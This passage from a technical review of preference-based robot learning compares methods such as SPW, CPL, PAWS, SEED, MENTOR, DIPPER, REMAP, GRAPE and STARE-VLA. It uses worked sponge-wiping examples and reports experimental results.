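At every label count, SPW beat all five comparison-only methods on six of the eight tasks. The listwise method did best at pulling a handle, so building a ranking can sometimes help more than weighting the steps. Results also varied a lot between runs. SPW's standard deviation on the box task was about 15 percentage points, so the small drop in its performance from 100 to 200 labels probably means little.

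The other methods in the table didn't have a demonstration, which makes the comparison unequal. But the demonstration alone can't explain the result on the box task. A policy that imitated it succeeded 17.6% of the time, and one that was rewarded for staying close to it succeeded 0.4% of the time. Imitating the demonstration first and then learning from 100 preferences led to a 0% success rate. SPW seems to have gained from using the demonstration to interpret the preferences.

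Two further tests support this explanation. As Gao and colleagues raised the temperature above 0.7, the weights became more equal and performance fell. When they used the same weights as targets in an extra loss term, as Hindsight PRIOR does, success on the sweeping task with 200 labels was 37%, compared with 75% for SPW. They suggest that the extra loss term conflicts with the one that fits the preferences.

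With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW closed the box 56% of the time and swept an object into a hole 70% of the time, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer.

### Does this give too little weight to mistakes?

A serious mistake usually looks unlike anything in an expert's demonstration, so SPW gives it little weight. Suppose the preferred clip shows a reach, a grasp and a firm hold, each at a distance of 0.1 from the demonstration, so each gets a weight of one third. The rejected clip shows the same reach and grasp, but then the arm drops the sponge, and the drop is at a distance of 1.0. With τ = 0.5, the reach and the grasp each get a weight of 0.46, and the drop gets only 0.08.

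If both clips start with the same total, the comparison changes the scores in these proportions:

| Moment | Change with equal weights | Change with SPW |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (in both clips) | 0 | −0.064 |
| Grasp (in both clips) | 0 | −0.064 |
| Hold (preferred clip) | +0.167 | +0.167 |
| Drop (rejected clip) | −0.167 | −0.038 |

With equal weights, the reach and the grasp cancel out, so the penalty correctly falls on the drop. With SPW, the good grasp is penalized more than the drop. The weights in each clip must add up to one, so lowering the weight on the mistake raises the weight on the rest of the rejected clip.

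The robot may still learn the task, because holding the sponge scores higher than dropping it and comparisons with clips that contain no grasp can raise the grasp's score again. SPW's results suggest this problem is often manageable. But Gao and colleagues didn't test clips that differed by a single mistake, so we don't know how often it occurs. Preference Transformer handled one such case better, because its attention weight rose when the walking robot flipped over.

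SPW could also undervalue a good alternative. If the only demonstration shows the expert grasping the sponge from the right, a firm grasp from the left may look like a deviation.

### Are people judging rewards or decisions?

So far, each step's score has been a reward, and the total has been the reward collected during the clip, or *partial return*. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge *regret* instead, which is how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

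Let V* be the largest total reward the robot could still collect from a given state. When the outcomes of actions are predictable and future rewards aren't discounted, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

A clip with perfect decisions has zero regret, even if it contains no reward. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

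Suppose the sponge robot earns 1 point for each centimetre it wipes of a 10-centimetre stain. At the start of clip A, the arm is already holding the sponge. It wipes 2 centimetres, then drops the sponge off the table and out of reach. In clip B, the arm picks up the sponge firmly but hasn't started wiping when the clip ends. In both clips, the robot could have wiped the whole stain from where it started.

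| | Clip A: wipes, then drops the sponge | Clip B: grasps the sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 2 | 0 |
| Best possible future reward at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Best possible future reward at the end | 0 | 10 |
| Regret | 8 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer clip A 88% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will prefer clip B more than 99.9% of the time, which seems much closer to what most people would choose.

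Regret also identifies the drop as the moment that matters in clip A, since all 8 points of regret come from it. The steps that wipe the stain have no regret, because each centimetre wiped earns a point that was available. But this calculation requires knowing V*. A model that learns only from comparisons still adds up a score for each step, so the equal-gradient problem remains. Using regret changes what the step scores mean but doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

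In the grid-world experiment, regret predicted people's choices only slightly better than partial return. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. The typical probability it assigned to a person's actual choice was about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. With large sets of preferences, both models produced nearly optimal policies, but regret did so more often with small sets.

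Unlike the players of this game, a person watching a robot arm may not know what the best possible policy would do. Also, if people judged purely by regret, two perfectly executed clips from different stages would look equally good, so stage reward bias would need another explanation.

Assmus and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip by adding the reward it shows to the reward they expect that robot to earn afterwards. Suppose the robot usually wipes only 4 centimetres after a good grasp. Clip B is then worth 4 and clip A is worth 2, so the model predicts an 88% preference for clip B. To judge clips this way, a person needs to know how this robot behaves, but not how a perfect one would.

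The choice of preference model also affects how researchers should test their methods. Most scripted teachers add up the reward in each clip, so they could prefer the robot that drops the sponge. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* generates its simulated labels from regret.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers an explanation for why standard reward models work even if people judge by regret. In that case, the scores these models learn would approximate the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best available action and more negative the worse an action is. Using it as a reward does little harm if developers avoid one pitfall, because it gives the robot guidance at every step.

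### Learning a policy without a reward model

Hejna and colleagues use the regret view to train a policy directly from comparisons. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied actions, the optimal advantage of an action equals α · log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s and α is a constant. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning or CPL, therefore replaces the step scores with the policy's own log-probabilities:

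P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ_A γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ) − Σ_B γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) makes the actions in preferred clips more likely and those in rejected clips less likely, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to one, so they can't all rise together, which removes the ambiguity about the reward's zero point. But apart from the discount factor, every step in a clip still gets the same gradient with respect to its log-probability, so CPL also needs contrasting comparisons to separate good actions from bad ones.

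Hejna and colleagues used the same 5,000 clips but included each one in more comparisons, and CPL improved on five of six Meta-World tasks. Adding comparisons between existing clips can therefore be useful even without recording new attempts.

CPL did best when the program compared every possible pair among 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million comparisons. A perfectly consistent person would still need about 25,000 comparisons to rank the clips. With only one comparison for every two clips, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that learned a reward first. When the policies worked from camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks. The program based its labels on an expert policy's estimate of regret, which matched CPL's assumption about how people judge clips.

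Results were mixed with human labels for simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored 109 on one hopping dataset, compared with 87 for Preference Transformer, but 48 compared with 77 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels didn't follow the regret model closely because one person had given them using rules planned in advance.

### Training on whole clips

Since comparisons don't determine the scores of single steps, it may be safer not to rely on those scores. PAWS, from Taranovic and colleagues, fits an advantage function to people's preferences in the usual way, then uses only each clip's total to train the policy. The policy imitates all the recorded clips, but gives more weight to those with a higher total advantage A(clip), by maximising

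Σ_clips exp(A(clip)/λ) · Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

With λ = 1, a clip with a total of 2 has about 7.4 times as much influence as one with a total of 0. Every action within a clip gets the same weight. A smaller λ makes the policy concentrate on fewer clips. In the manipulation experiments, Taranovic and colleagues set λ so that about 10% of the data had a meaningful influence.

The table shows average success on the ten Meta-World tasks using automatic labels, with ten runs per task. The 64-step clips came from four policies of different quality.

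| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the clips without using preferences | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Learning step scores, then training a policy on them | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

PAWS had a clear lead with 500 labels, but with 50 it was less than one point ahead of Preference Transformer. CPL did worse than plain imitation with 50 labels, which fits its need for many contrasting comparisons.

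In a more direct test, Taranovic and colleagues kept the same type of advantage function and changed only how the policy used it. When they weighted each action by its own score instead of the clip's total, average success fell from 78% to 67% with 500 labels, and from 51% to 40% with 50. In another test, they trained the advantage function on 64-step clips but updated the policy with shorter pieces. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. Both results suggest that the learned scores are more reliable when the policy uses them as the training comparisons did.

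Ten people outside the research team also gave 50 preferences each on two tasks. With their labels, PAWS opened a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation. On the button-pressing task, PAWS succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer.

PAWS mostly avoids the credit assignment problem rather than solving it. Taranovic and colleagues measured how closely the trained policies' ranking of actions within a clip matched the expert's, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. PAWS averaged only 0.22, although weighting single actions did even worse, at 0.05.

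Giving every action the same weight works best when a clip is consistently good or bad. The clips in these experiments probably were, because each came from a single policy. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS is less suitable for clips of mixed quality. Such clips are likely in a task with several stages. If the arm grasps the sponge well but pushes it badly, the policy will imitate both actions or ignore both, depending on whether the clip's total is high or low.

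## Can the task be split into separately learned parts?

PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, which works poorly when a good grasp comes before a bad push. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* separates the grasp from the push by dividing control between two levels. A high-level policy chooses the next *skill*, such as picking up the sponge, or the next *sub-goal*, such as a new position for the sponge. A low-level policy or a pre-programmed controller turns that choice into movements. People then judge only the high-level choices.

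The best evidence that splitting a task into separately learned parts saves feedback comes from a physical robot arm that learned three tasks from people's judgments of the skills it proposed. Most other methods of this kind have learned mainly from labels that a program generated. Splitting a task also creates a new problem, because a grasp that looks good by itself may make the push that follows impossible.

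### Judging choices instead of movements

Suppose an attempt at the sponge task takes 200 steps, 100 to pick up the sponge and 100 to push it. The high-level policy makes only two choices, where to grasp and where to push, so a person's verdict on the whole attempt covers two choices instead of 200 movements. If the person judges each choice separately, it is clear which choice each verdict is about.

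Some ambiguity remains when people compare longer sequences of skill choices. If each clip contains five skills that last ten steps each, and no two clips overlap, 100 comparisons cover 10,000 movements but only 1,000 skill choices. The matrix argument behind Contrastive Preference Learning implies that at least 9,900 independent changes to the movement scores would go undetected, compared with at least 900 for the choice scores. This lower bound is eleven times smaller for choices, but every choice in a clip still gets equal credit.

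Skills also help the arm reach the later stages more often. An arm that picks at random from five skills, instead of making random movements, will choose "pick up" and then "push" once in 25 attempts on average. It still has to find the right locations, so the chance of success is lower, but people will see some pushing much earlier.

### Learning skills from imperfect recordings

In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) extracted skills from recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Earlier methods needed clean demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues mixed 601 expert attempts with 601 attempts by a policy that moved at random, and used feedback to tell the two kinds apart.

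Their method, SkiP, first collects good-or-bad labels for 10% of the recordings, about 120 labels. A classifier learns from these to estimate the probability P that any recording is good. A second network then learns to compress ten consecutive actions into a short code z and to reconstruct the actions from z and the current state. Each code is a skill. The network maximises

Σ P(recording is good) · [reconstruction quality − penalty for irregular codes]

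so a recording with P = 0.95 has 19 times as much influence as one with P = 0.05. The skills therefore mostly reproduce expert movements.

In the second phase, soft actor-critic learns which skill to use in each state. It gets its reward from a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of clips, each five skills long. This is PEBBLE's method with skills in place of single actions.

Each of the six test tasks had one to three subtasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Most of the tasks needed 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six, SkiP eventually did as well as a method that had clean demonstrations and the true reward. A version of PEBBLE that chose single actions did worse, even though it had first imitated the expert recordings. When Wang and colleagues left out the 120 labels and extracted skills from all the recordings equally, the robot couldn't solve any of the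 tasks.

Replacing the comparisons with the same number of queries for labels of completed subtasks gave worse results on five of the six tasks. This supports the idea that comparisons are useful because they reward partial progress.

A program gave all the labels. Its first task, separating expert movement from random movement, was easy because the two look so different. Recordings from a real workplace would contain near misses and clumsy successes, and 120 labels might not be enough to sort them. The program compared clips by how much closer each one brought the scene to its finished state, a measure of progress that a person would have to judge by eye.

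### Approving a skill before the robot uses it

In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) gave the robot ready-made skills for reaching, picking, placing, pushing and opening the gripper. Each skill takes parameters such as a location. Their method, SEED, draws the proposed skill on a camera image of the workspace, and a person presses a key to rate it good or bad. If the robot proposes to pick up a broom but the marked point is far from the handle, the person rejects the proposal and the arm doesn't move.

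A critic network learns to predict these verdicts, and the policy learns to propose skills and parameters that the critic rates highly. Nearly all proposals are bad early in training, so each update uses equal numbers of approved and rejected ones. In the experiments on a physical arm, the program also subtracts 0.1 when a proposal isn't near any relevant object.

Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED on three tasks with a physical arm:

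- sweeping a toy into a dustpan with a broom
- putting a toy in a drawer and closing it
- moving a skillet to a stove, then a sausage to the skillet and from there to a bun.

One person trained the arm twice on each of the three tasks, and it learned them all. With the same amount of feedback, TAMER, in which the person judges every small movement, never completed a task. One skill takes about 100 small movements, so 250 judgments of skills can cover 25,000 movements rather than 250.

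But TAMER also had to learn how to move the arm, which SEED's controllers could already do. Comparing SEED with MAPLE-aff is a fairer test of the feedback, since MAPLE-aff uses similar skills and a hand-written reward for choosing sensible locations. Within 250 skill choices, SEED picked up the skillet nine times on average and MAPLE-aff once. Hiranaka and colleagues ran this comparison only on the first step of the hotdog task, because MAPLE-aff was slow and risky to train on a real arm.

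Rejecting proposals before the arm moves also made training safer. In the sweeping task, 1.1% of SEED's decisions led to accidents that risked damage or required someone to reset the scene, compared with 8.5% of MAPLE-aff's. In the hotdog task, the figures were 0.5% and 3.5%.

SEED's second training run on each task went much better than the first, which Hiranaka and colleagues attribute to people learning to give better feedback. With only two runs per task, the trainer's experience may have affected the results as much as the algorithm did. SEED also doesn't learn from comparisons. The trainer judges whether each proposal is acceptable, but not which of two acceptable grasps is better.

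### Keeping sub-goals within reach

Ready-made skills limit the robot to what an engineer anticipated. In a more flexible design, the high-level policy outputs a sub-goal, such as a position for the sponge, and the low-level policy learns how to reach it.

In *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a labeller sees two sub-goals, each with the state in which the policy proposed it, and picks the better one. A reward model scores each sub-goal, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two scores instead of two sums of per-step rewards, so there is no need to work out which step led to the preference.

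People will tend to prefer sub-goals close to the final goal. Early in training that is bad advice, because a low-level policy that can barely touch the sponge learns nothing from being told to move it across the table. MENTOR therefore subtracts a penalty from the score of any sub-goal that is too far away:

score = r − α · max(d − k, 0)

Here d is the distance from the current position to the sub-goal, k is the distance the robot can currently manage, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The program raises k when the low-level policy reaches most of its sub-goals and lowers k when the policy often fails.

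Suppose k is 0.3 and α is 2. The first sub-goal, moving the sponge to the far side of the stain, has a rating of 0.9 and a distance of 0.7. That distance exceeds k by 0.4, so the score is 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. The second sub-goal, moving the sponge to the near edge, has a rating of 0.4 and a distance of 0.25. That distance is below k, so the score stays at 0.4 and the second sub-goal is selected. If k is 0.7, the first sub-goal has no penalty and is selected with a score of 0.9.

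Straight-line distance would be misleading when an obstacle is in the way, so a network learns the distance d between two states from the robot's own attempts, as the share of an attempt's steps that lies between them. Sub-goals the robot failed to reach get a distance of 1. STAIR also uses travel time, but to match clips for comparison rather than to limit what the robot tries.

Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on five simulated manipulation tasks and one navigation task. It learned faster than PEBBLE, which rarely made progress, and faster than hindsight relabelling, a method that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the robot ended up. The effect of the feedback itself was clear in a test that counted the episodes needed for 100% success:

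| Feedback | Episodes needed | Approximate labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,522 | 0 |
| 10 labels every 100 episodes | 1,820 | 180 |
| 50 labels every 25 episodes | 1,406 | 2,800 |

The first 180 labels nearly halved the training time. Using about 15 times as many labels reduced it by only another 23%, so a small amount of advice about direction was enough here.

In most experiments, a program gave the labels. For the manipulation tasks, it chose the sub-goal closer to the final goal, so its labels added little that the robot couldn't compute by itself. Zhou and colleagues also collected human labels on two tasks. These differed from the program's labels 10% to 20% of the time, and the robot learned from them about as fast, though this was tested in only one training run per task.

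MENTOR's low-level policy earns reward only for reaching sub-goals and, in one of its two versions, for exploring. Mistaken human preferences can therefore send the robot to the wrong place, but they can't directly corrupt its ability to reach the sub-goals it is given.

### When the lower level keeps changing

Training both levels at once can also make earlier data misleading. Suppose the high-level policy sets the goal of moving the sponge to the edge of the stain, and the low-level policy drops the sponge. The replay buffer records that goal as a poor choice. After another week of training, the low-level policy could reach the same goal easily, but the buffer still contains the old record. Researchers call this *non-stationarity* because the result of a high-level choice changes while the high-level policy is learning from it.

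Two related methods use preferences to reduce the problem. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model on comparisons between sequences of sub-goals, then uses it to replace the old rewards in the high-level replay buffer. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIPPER, which skips the reward model and trains the high-level policy directly on the comparisons.

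In both methods, a program produces the training labels instead of people. After each sub-goal, it checks whether the robot has reached the final goal. It then adds up the results for two sequences and marks the one with the higher total as preferred. Early in training, most sequences would score zero, so PIPER picks a state the robot reached in one of the two sequences and treats it as the goal. This turns many ties into usable comparisons.

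The high-level learning signal still depends partly on the changing low-level policy, although both papers argue that it no longer does. A label stays fixed once the program has assigned it, but it records where an older low-level policy ended up, so it can still favour sub-goals that only the older policy could reach easily. In PIPER, the label includes an estimate of how well the current low-level policy can reach each sub-goal. Relabelling also can't change the recorded states that followed each choice.

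That estimate is meant to discourage impossible sub-goals. The low-level policy has a value function V(s, g), which predicts how well it will do at reaching sub-goal g from state s. PIPER adds α · V to the score of each choice before comparing two sequences. In the pick-and-place task, α was only 0.0001, while reaching the final goal changes the score by one point, so the extra term should mostly break ties between equally successful sequences. Still, removing it clearly hurt performance on picking and pushing, though it made little difference on the other three tasks.

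DIPPER builds the same idea into its training formula. The predicted preference between two sequences A and B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ_A [β · log π(g | s) + λ · gap] − Σ_B [β · log π(g | s) + λ · gap] )

where π is the high-level policy, and the gap is the difference between the best achievable low-level value for a sub-goal and the value that the current low-level policy achieves. When the gap is large, the policy needs less probability on that sub-goal to explain the same preference. If two sub-goals deserve equal scores but their gaps are 0 and 2, then with β and λ both at 1 the policy makes the harder one about seven times less likely. Apart from the gap, this is close to Contrastive Preference Learning with sub-goals in place of movements.

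In practice, the program estimates the best achievable value by training the low-level value function a little more. The high-level policy can set impossible sub-goals if λ is too small, and it keeps setting trivial ones if λ is too large.

DIPPER outperformed the other methods on simulated picking, pushing and kitchen tasks, by up to 40% according to Singh and colleagues. Three of the other methods did better than DIPPER on the easier maze task. On the harder tasks, every method had one human demonstration to help train the low-level policy. The comparison with PIPER is less informative because the tested version left out goal relabelling, which had helped PIPER most on picking and pushing.

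DIPPER used about 10,000 comparisons for each environment. A person working at the pace of the 2017 labellers would need 8 to 14 hours to answer them. Both methods are better described as ways of stabilising hierarchical training than as ways of learning what people want. In the PIPER paper, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may contain information that the generated labels miss, such as a wish that the robot avoid hitting walls.

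### Separating the task from personal preference

Liu and Chen's fading task reward splits a task differently, by what people already know about it. In their example of a handshake, everyone knows that the robot's hand has to move towards the person's hand, but the right amount of force depends on the person. An engineer can write a rough reward for the movement, and the robot can learn the right force from comparisons.

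Their training reward is

r = λₜ · r_task + r_preference, with λₜ = λ₀ · (T − t)/T

where T is the length of training and λ₀ is the starting weight of the rough task reward. In the feeding task, the preferences concern matters such as not pressing too hard. The robot finds successful behaviour sooner, so people can spend more of their comparisons on force and speed.

Liu and Chen let the rough task reward fade because it is imprecise and might distort the final behaviour. The learned reward then has to cover the whole task by itself. If the robot soon learns to wipe the stain, and people compare only successful attempts and prefer those with a lighter touch, their answers won't show that wiping is better than not wiping. Once the task reward has gone, the arm could earn the highest score by barely touching the sponge. Some early comparisons between successes and failures would prevent this,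 as would keeping a small reward for completing the task.

### Writing the stages as a machine

The approaches above leave the order of the stages for the high-level policy to discover. A *reward machine* states it explicitly. This is a finite-state machine, meaning a list of states and rules for moving between them. Each rule names an event that triggers the move and the reward that the robot receives for it. Here is one for a version of the sponge task in which the arm must dip the sponge in cleaning fluid:

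| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper | Arm grasps a dry sponge | Dry sponge | 1 |
| Dry sponge | Arm dips the sponge | Wet sponge | 1 |
| Wet sponge | Sponge crosses the stain | Finished | 5 |
| Dry sponge | Arm drops the sponge | Empty gripper | −1 |
| Wet sponge | Arm drops the sponge | Empty gripper | −2 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no points, so wiping with a dry sponge scores zero. The penalties cancel points already earned, so the arm can't accumulate points by repeatedly grasping and dropping the sponge. The policy also receives the machine's current state as input, so it can tell a wet sponge from a dry one even though they look the same.

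The table also lacks a state for an empty gripper and a wet sponge. After the arm drops a wet sponge, the machine returns to "empty gripper", which doesn't record that the sponge is wet. Such omissions are easy to make when writing a machine by hand.

REMAP (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) learns the machine by adapting L*, a classic query-based algorithm for learning finite-state machines. L* requires the correct output for a sequence of events, but people would struggle to say how many points "grasp, dip, wipe" is worth. REMAP therefore uses *preference queries*, in which a person judges whether one sequence deserves more reward than another, less, or the same.

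REMAP keeps a table in which each sequence's reward is an unknown. If the teacher rates "grasp, dip, wipe" above "grasp, wipe, dip", REMAP records an inequality between their rewards. If the teacher rates two sequences equally, REMAP merges their unknowns. When the table contains enough answers to define a complete machine, a constraint solver finds rewards consistent with all the answers.

REMAP then makes an *equivalence query* to check whether this machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a sequence that the machine gets wrong, and REMAP adds it to the table and continues.

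Hsiung and colleagues proved that the procedure stops and produces a correct machine. Neural reward models have no comparable guarantee. However, the proof relies on a teacher who answers consistently and can find any error in a proposed machine. Checking a whole machine is much harder than comparing two sequences, and few people could do it reliably for a machine with many states. The experiments used small grid worlds and a program as the teacher, so they don't show how human mistakes would affect the method.

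A robot also needs detectors that recognise each event. In a grid world, the program records when the agent picks something up, but a physical arm needs a camera system to distinguish holding the sponge from merely touching it. If the system recognises each of the three events 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the machine will follow only 86% of successful attempts to the end. False detections can be worse, because if the system reports a grasp that didn't happen and then a dip, the arm can earn the full reward for moving an empty gripper over the stain.

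### When a good stage spoils the whole

Splitting a task moves some of the work from the labeller to whoever prepares the robot. Depending on the method, someone has to program SEED's skills, collect SkiP's recordings, choose what a sub-goal describes or build the event detectors for a reward machine. Other methods mark the stages with written rules or learned progress scores, which can reduce this work but may put the boundaries between them in the wrong place.

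Errors at the boundary between two stages carry over into later stages. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 59% of the time. The real rate may be lower, because a robot that practised pushing with a neatly held sponge may fail when the sponge sits crookedly in its gripper.

Stages can conflict even when the robot performs each one well. Suppose the arm can grasp the sponge around the middle or along its upper edge. The middle grasp is more secure, but the fingers reach below the sponge and hit the table during the push.

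| | Firm grasp around the middle | Loose grasp along the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp succeeds | 95% | 80% |
| Push succeeds after this grasp | 20% | 80% |
| Both succeed | 19% | 64% |

A person who sees only the grasp will probably prefer a firm one, even if it makes the later stages fail, and the robot will then learn to fail at the task. The grasp's score should therefore include the chance that the later stages will succeed from the resulting position.

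SEED doesn't calculate this chance. Its critic predicts whether the person will approve the current proposal, so the person has to foresee the trouble with the push. PIPER and DIPPER do compare whole sequences, and their high-level policies can learn that some early sub-goals lead to failure later. But in their pick-and-place task, a sub-goal specifies the block's position, not how the gripper holds it. If both grasps lift the sponge to the same place, the low-level policy gets the same reward for each, and the high-level policy can't specify the looser one.

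Comparisons of complete attempts could correct the preference for the firm grasp, as long as some attempts use the loose one. If people judge the grasps first and the robot then uses only the firm one, no later clip will show that the loose one would have worked.

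## How are large pretrained robot policies tuned with preferences?

Comparing complete attempts can reveal that a firm grasp ruins the push, but it can also penalize a good grasp because the push that followed went badly. This problem affects the tuning of *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large pretrained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers train a VLA on many recorded demonstrations, then tune it for particular tasks through imitation, preferences or trial and error.

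In simulation, comparing attempts stage by stage has worked better than comparing whole attempts, but it adds only a few percentage points once the robot also practises online. Programs, not people, supplied those preferences. Human judgements have helped physical robots handle cloth, rope and food, but only in small tests with much smaller policies. The most convincing results on long physical tasks come from a method that uses success labels and human corrections instead of comparisons.

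### Tuning without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), developed for language models, trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It resembles Contrastive Preference Learning, but it measures every change against the starting policy.

Suppose we want a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from the starting policy π₀. If β sets the cost of moving away, the best such policy satisfies

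reward of an attempt = β · log [ π(attempt) / π₀(attempt) ] + constant

The constant is the same for all attempts with the same instruction and starting scene, so it disappears when we subtract one attempt's reward from another's. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that contains only the two policies. If a labeller prefers attempt A to attempt B, the loss is

Loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(A)/π₀(A) − log π(B)/π₀(B) ] )

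Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, call this *trajectory-wise preference optimisation* when A and B are complete attempts. The log-ratio for an attempt is the sum of the log-ratios for its actions:

log π(B)/π₀(B) = Σₜ log [ π(aₜ | oₜ) / π₀(aₜ | oₜ) ]

where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the robot observes. Much as in Contrastive Preference Learning, this sum treats every action in B alike, so a good grasp becomes less likely along with the failed push that follows it.

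Two physical grasps never match exactly, so they don't fully cancel out when two attempts are compared, and the errors are unlikely to average out over a few dozen attempts.

### How GRAPE generates its preferences

GRAPE uses stages only to decide which attempt at a task is better. One model splits the task into stages, another finds key points on the objects, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage, such as a penalty for collisions. GRAPE combines these costs with a success flag and the policy's probability of producing the attempt, then pairs the best and worst attempts at each task.

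Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage scores, exp(−cost), to reflect that later stages depend on earlier ones. But multiplying exponentials is the same as adding the costs, so a given cost lowers the score equally whether it comes from a grasp or a push. The published weights are also puzzling because, if costs can't be negative, the stages contribute at most 0.01 to the final score, while success contributes 2. Even so, removing the stage costs lowered average success in simulation from 43% to 37%.

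For the tests on a physical arm, Zhang and colleagues tuned OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 320 demonstrations. The tuned model made five attempts at each of 15 tasks, and the program selected 30 of these attempts for preference training. The researchers then tested each policy ten times on 30 tasks, many of which involved new objects, backgrounds or instructions. GRAPE, which compares whole attempts, succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for imitation alone and 39.3% for a version of DPO that used preferences about single steps.

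The cost functions can also change what the robot prioritises. When Zhang and colleagues emphasised safety, the collision rate on the physical arm fell from 53% to 30%, and the success rate in the same tests rose from 35% to 54%.

### Comparing attempts stage by stage

*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) puts the stages into the loss itself. Hand-written rules divide each attempt into stages, which in a pick-and-place task are reach, grasp, transport and place. For example, transport begins when the object rises above a small height, and placing begins when it comes close enough to the goal. The method compares two attempts at a stage only if the previous stage succeeded, so a failed grasp doesn't count as a bad example of transport.

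Each stage also has a cost that grades partial success. For reaching, it is the average distance between the gripper and the object. For transport, it is the average distance between the object and its goal. If q is the average log-ratio of the actions in a stage, the stage's score is

q̂ = q − λ · cost

where λ sets the influence of the cost. The loss applies the DPO formula to each stage separately and averages the results.

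To see the effect, take two attempts at the sponge task. Attempt A grasps the sponge slightly off-centre but wipes the stain. Attempt B has a better grasp, but its push misses the stain. Each attempt has 40 steps of reaching, 20 of grasping and 40 of pushing. The average distances from the target, in metres, are:

| Stage | Attempt A (preferred) | Attempt B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.10 | 0.10 |
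| Grasp | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Push | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Let β = 1 and λ = 10, and suppose training has just begun, so π and π₀ are identical. The whole-attempt loss here averages the log-ratios over all 100 steps, as in Xu and colleagues' version, to make the losses comparable. The next table shows the total downward push on the log-probabilities of B's actions in each stage.

| Stage of attempt B | Whole-attempt loss | Stage-wise loss as published | Stage-wise loss with the cost's sign reversed |
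|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Grasp | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Push | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The published formula has the weakest effect on the push, the one stage that went wrong. The recorded cost doesn't depend on the policy, so it can make the update stronger or weaker but can't indicate which actions to change. When the rejected attempt has a much higher cost, the update shrinks, as if the policy had already largely learned the preference. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite effect, a focus on the stages where the two attempts differ most. Reversing the sign of the cost would produce that effect, so the error may be in the printed formula rather than in the program they ran.

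All three versions also make B's better grasp less likely. The main text describes stage-level preferences, but the published algorithm gives every stage the label of the whole attempt, so A's grasp counts as better because A wiped the stain. Labelling each stage separately would mark B's grasp and A's push as the preferred ones.

### How much does the stage-wise step add?

In the complete method, the policy first imitates demonstrations, then learns from stage-wise preferences, and finally practises online with extra rewards for progress within each stage. A policy trained this way from OpenVLA reached 98.0% success on four tasks in the simulator SimplerEnv and 96.4% on four in ManiSkill3. Xu and colleagues also tested the method with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

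| Training | SimplerEnv, OpenVLA | SimplerEnv, π0.5 | ManiSkill3, OpenVLA | ManiSkill3, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.7% | 57.1% | 15.0% | 25.6% |
| Imitation, then GRAPE | 43.9% | 53.6% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| Imitation, then stage-wise preferences | 51.6% | 60.5% | 20.8% | 27.7% |
| Imitation, then online practice | 94.6% | 84.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| All three phases | 98.0% | 91.5% | 96.4% | 89.9% |

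Most of the improvement comes from online practice. Adding stage-wise preferences before online practice raised success by 3.4 and 3.0 points with OpenVLA, and by 7.0 and 3.2 points with π0.5. Without online practice, stage-wise preferences raised success by 2 to 10 points over imitation. The largest gain on a single task was in stacking one block on another, where OpenVLA's success rose from 21% to 44%, while GRAPE reached 23%.

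These results support comparing stages instead of whole attempts. But the tables don't include GRAPE followed by the same online practice, so we can't tell how much of the final 3 to 7 points comes from comparing stages and how much from extra preference training of any kind. Xu and colleagues also reported each method's best checkpoint under the same evaluation protocol, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

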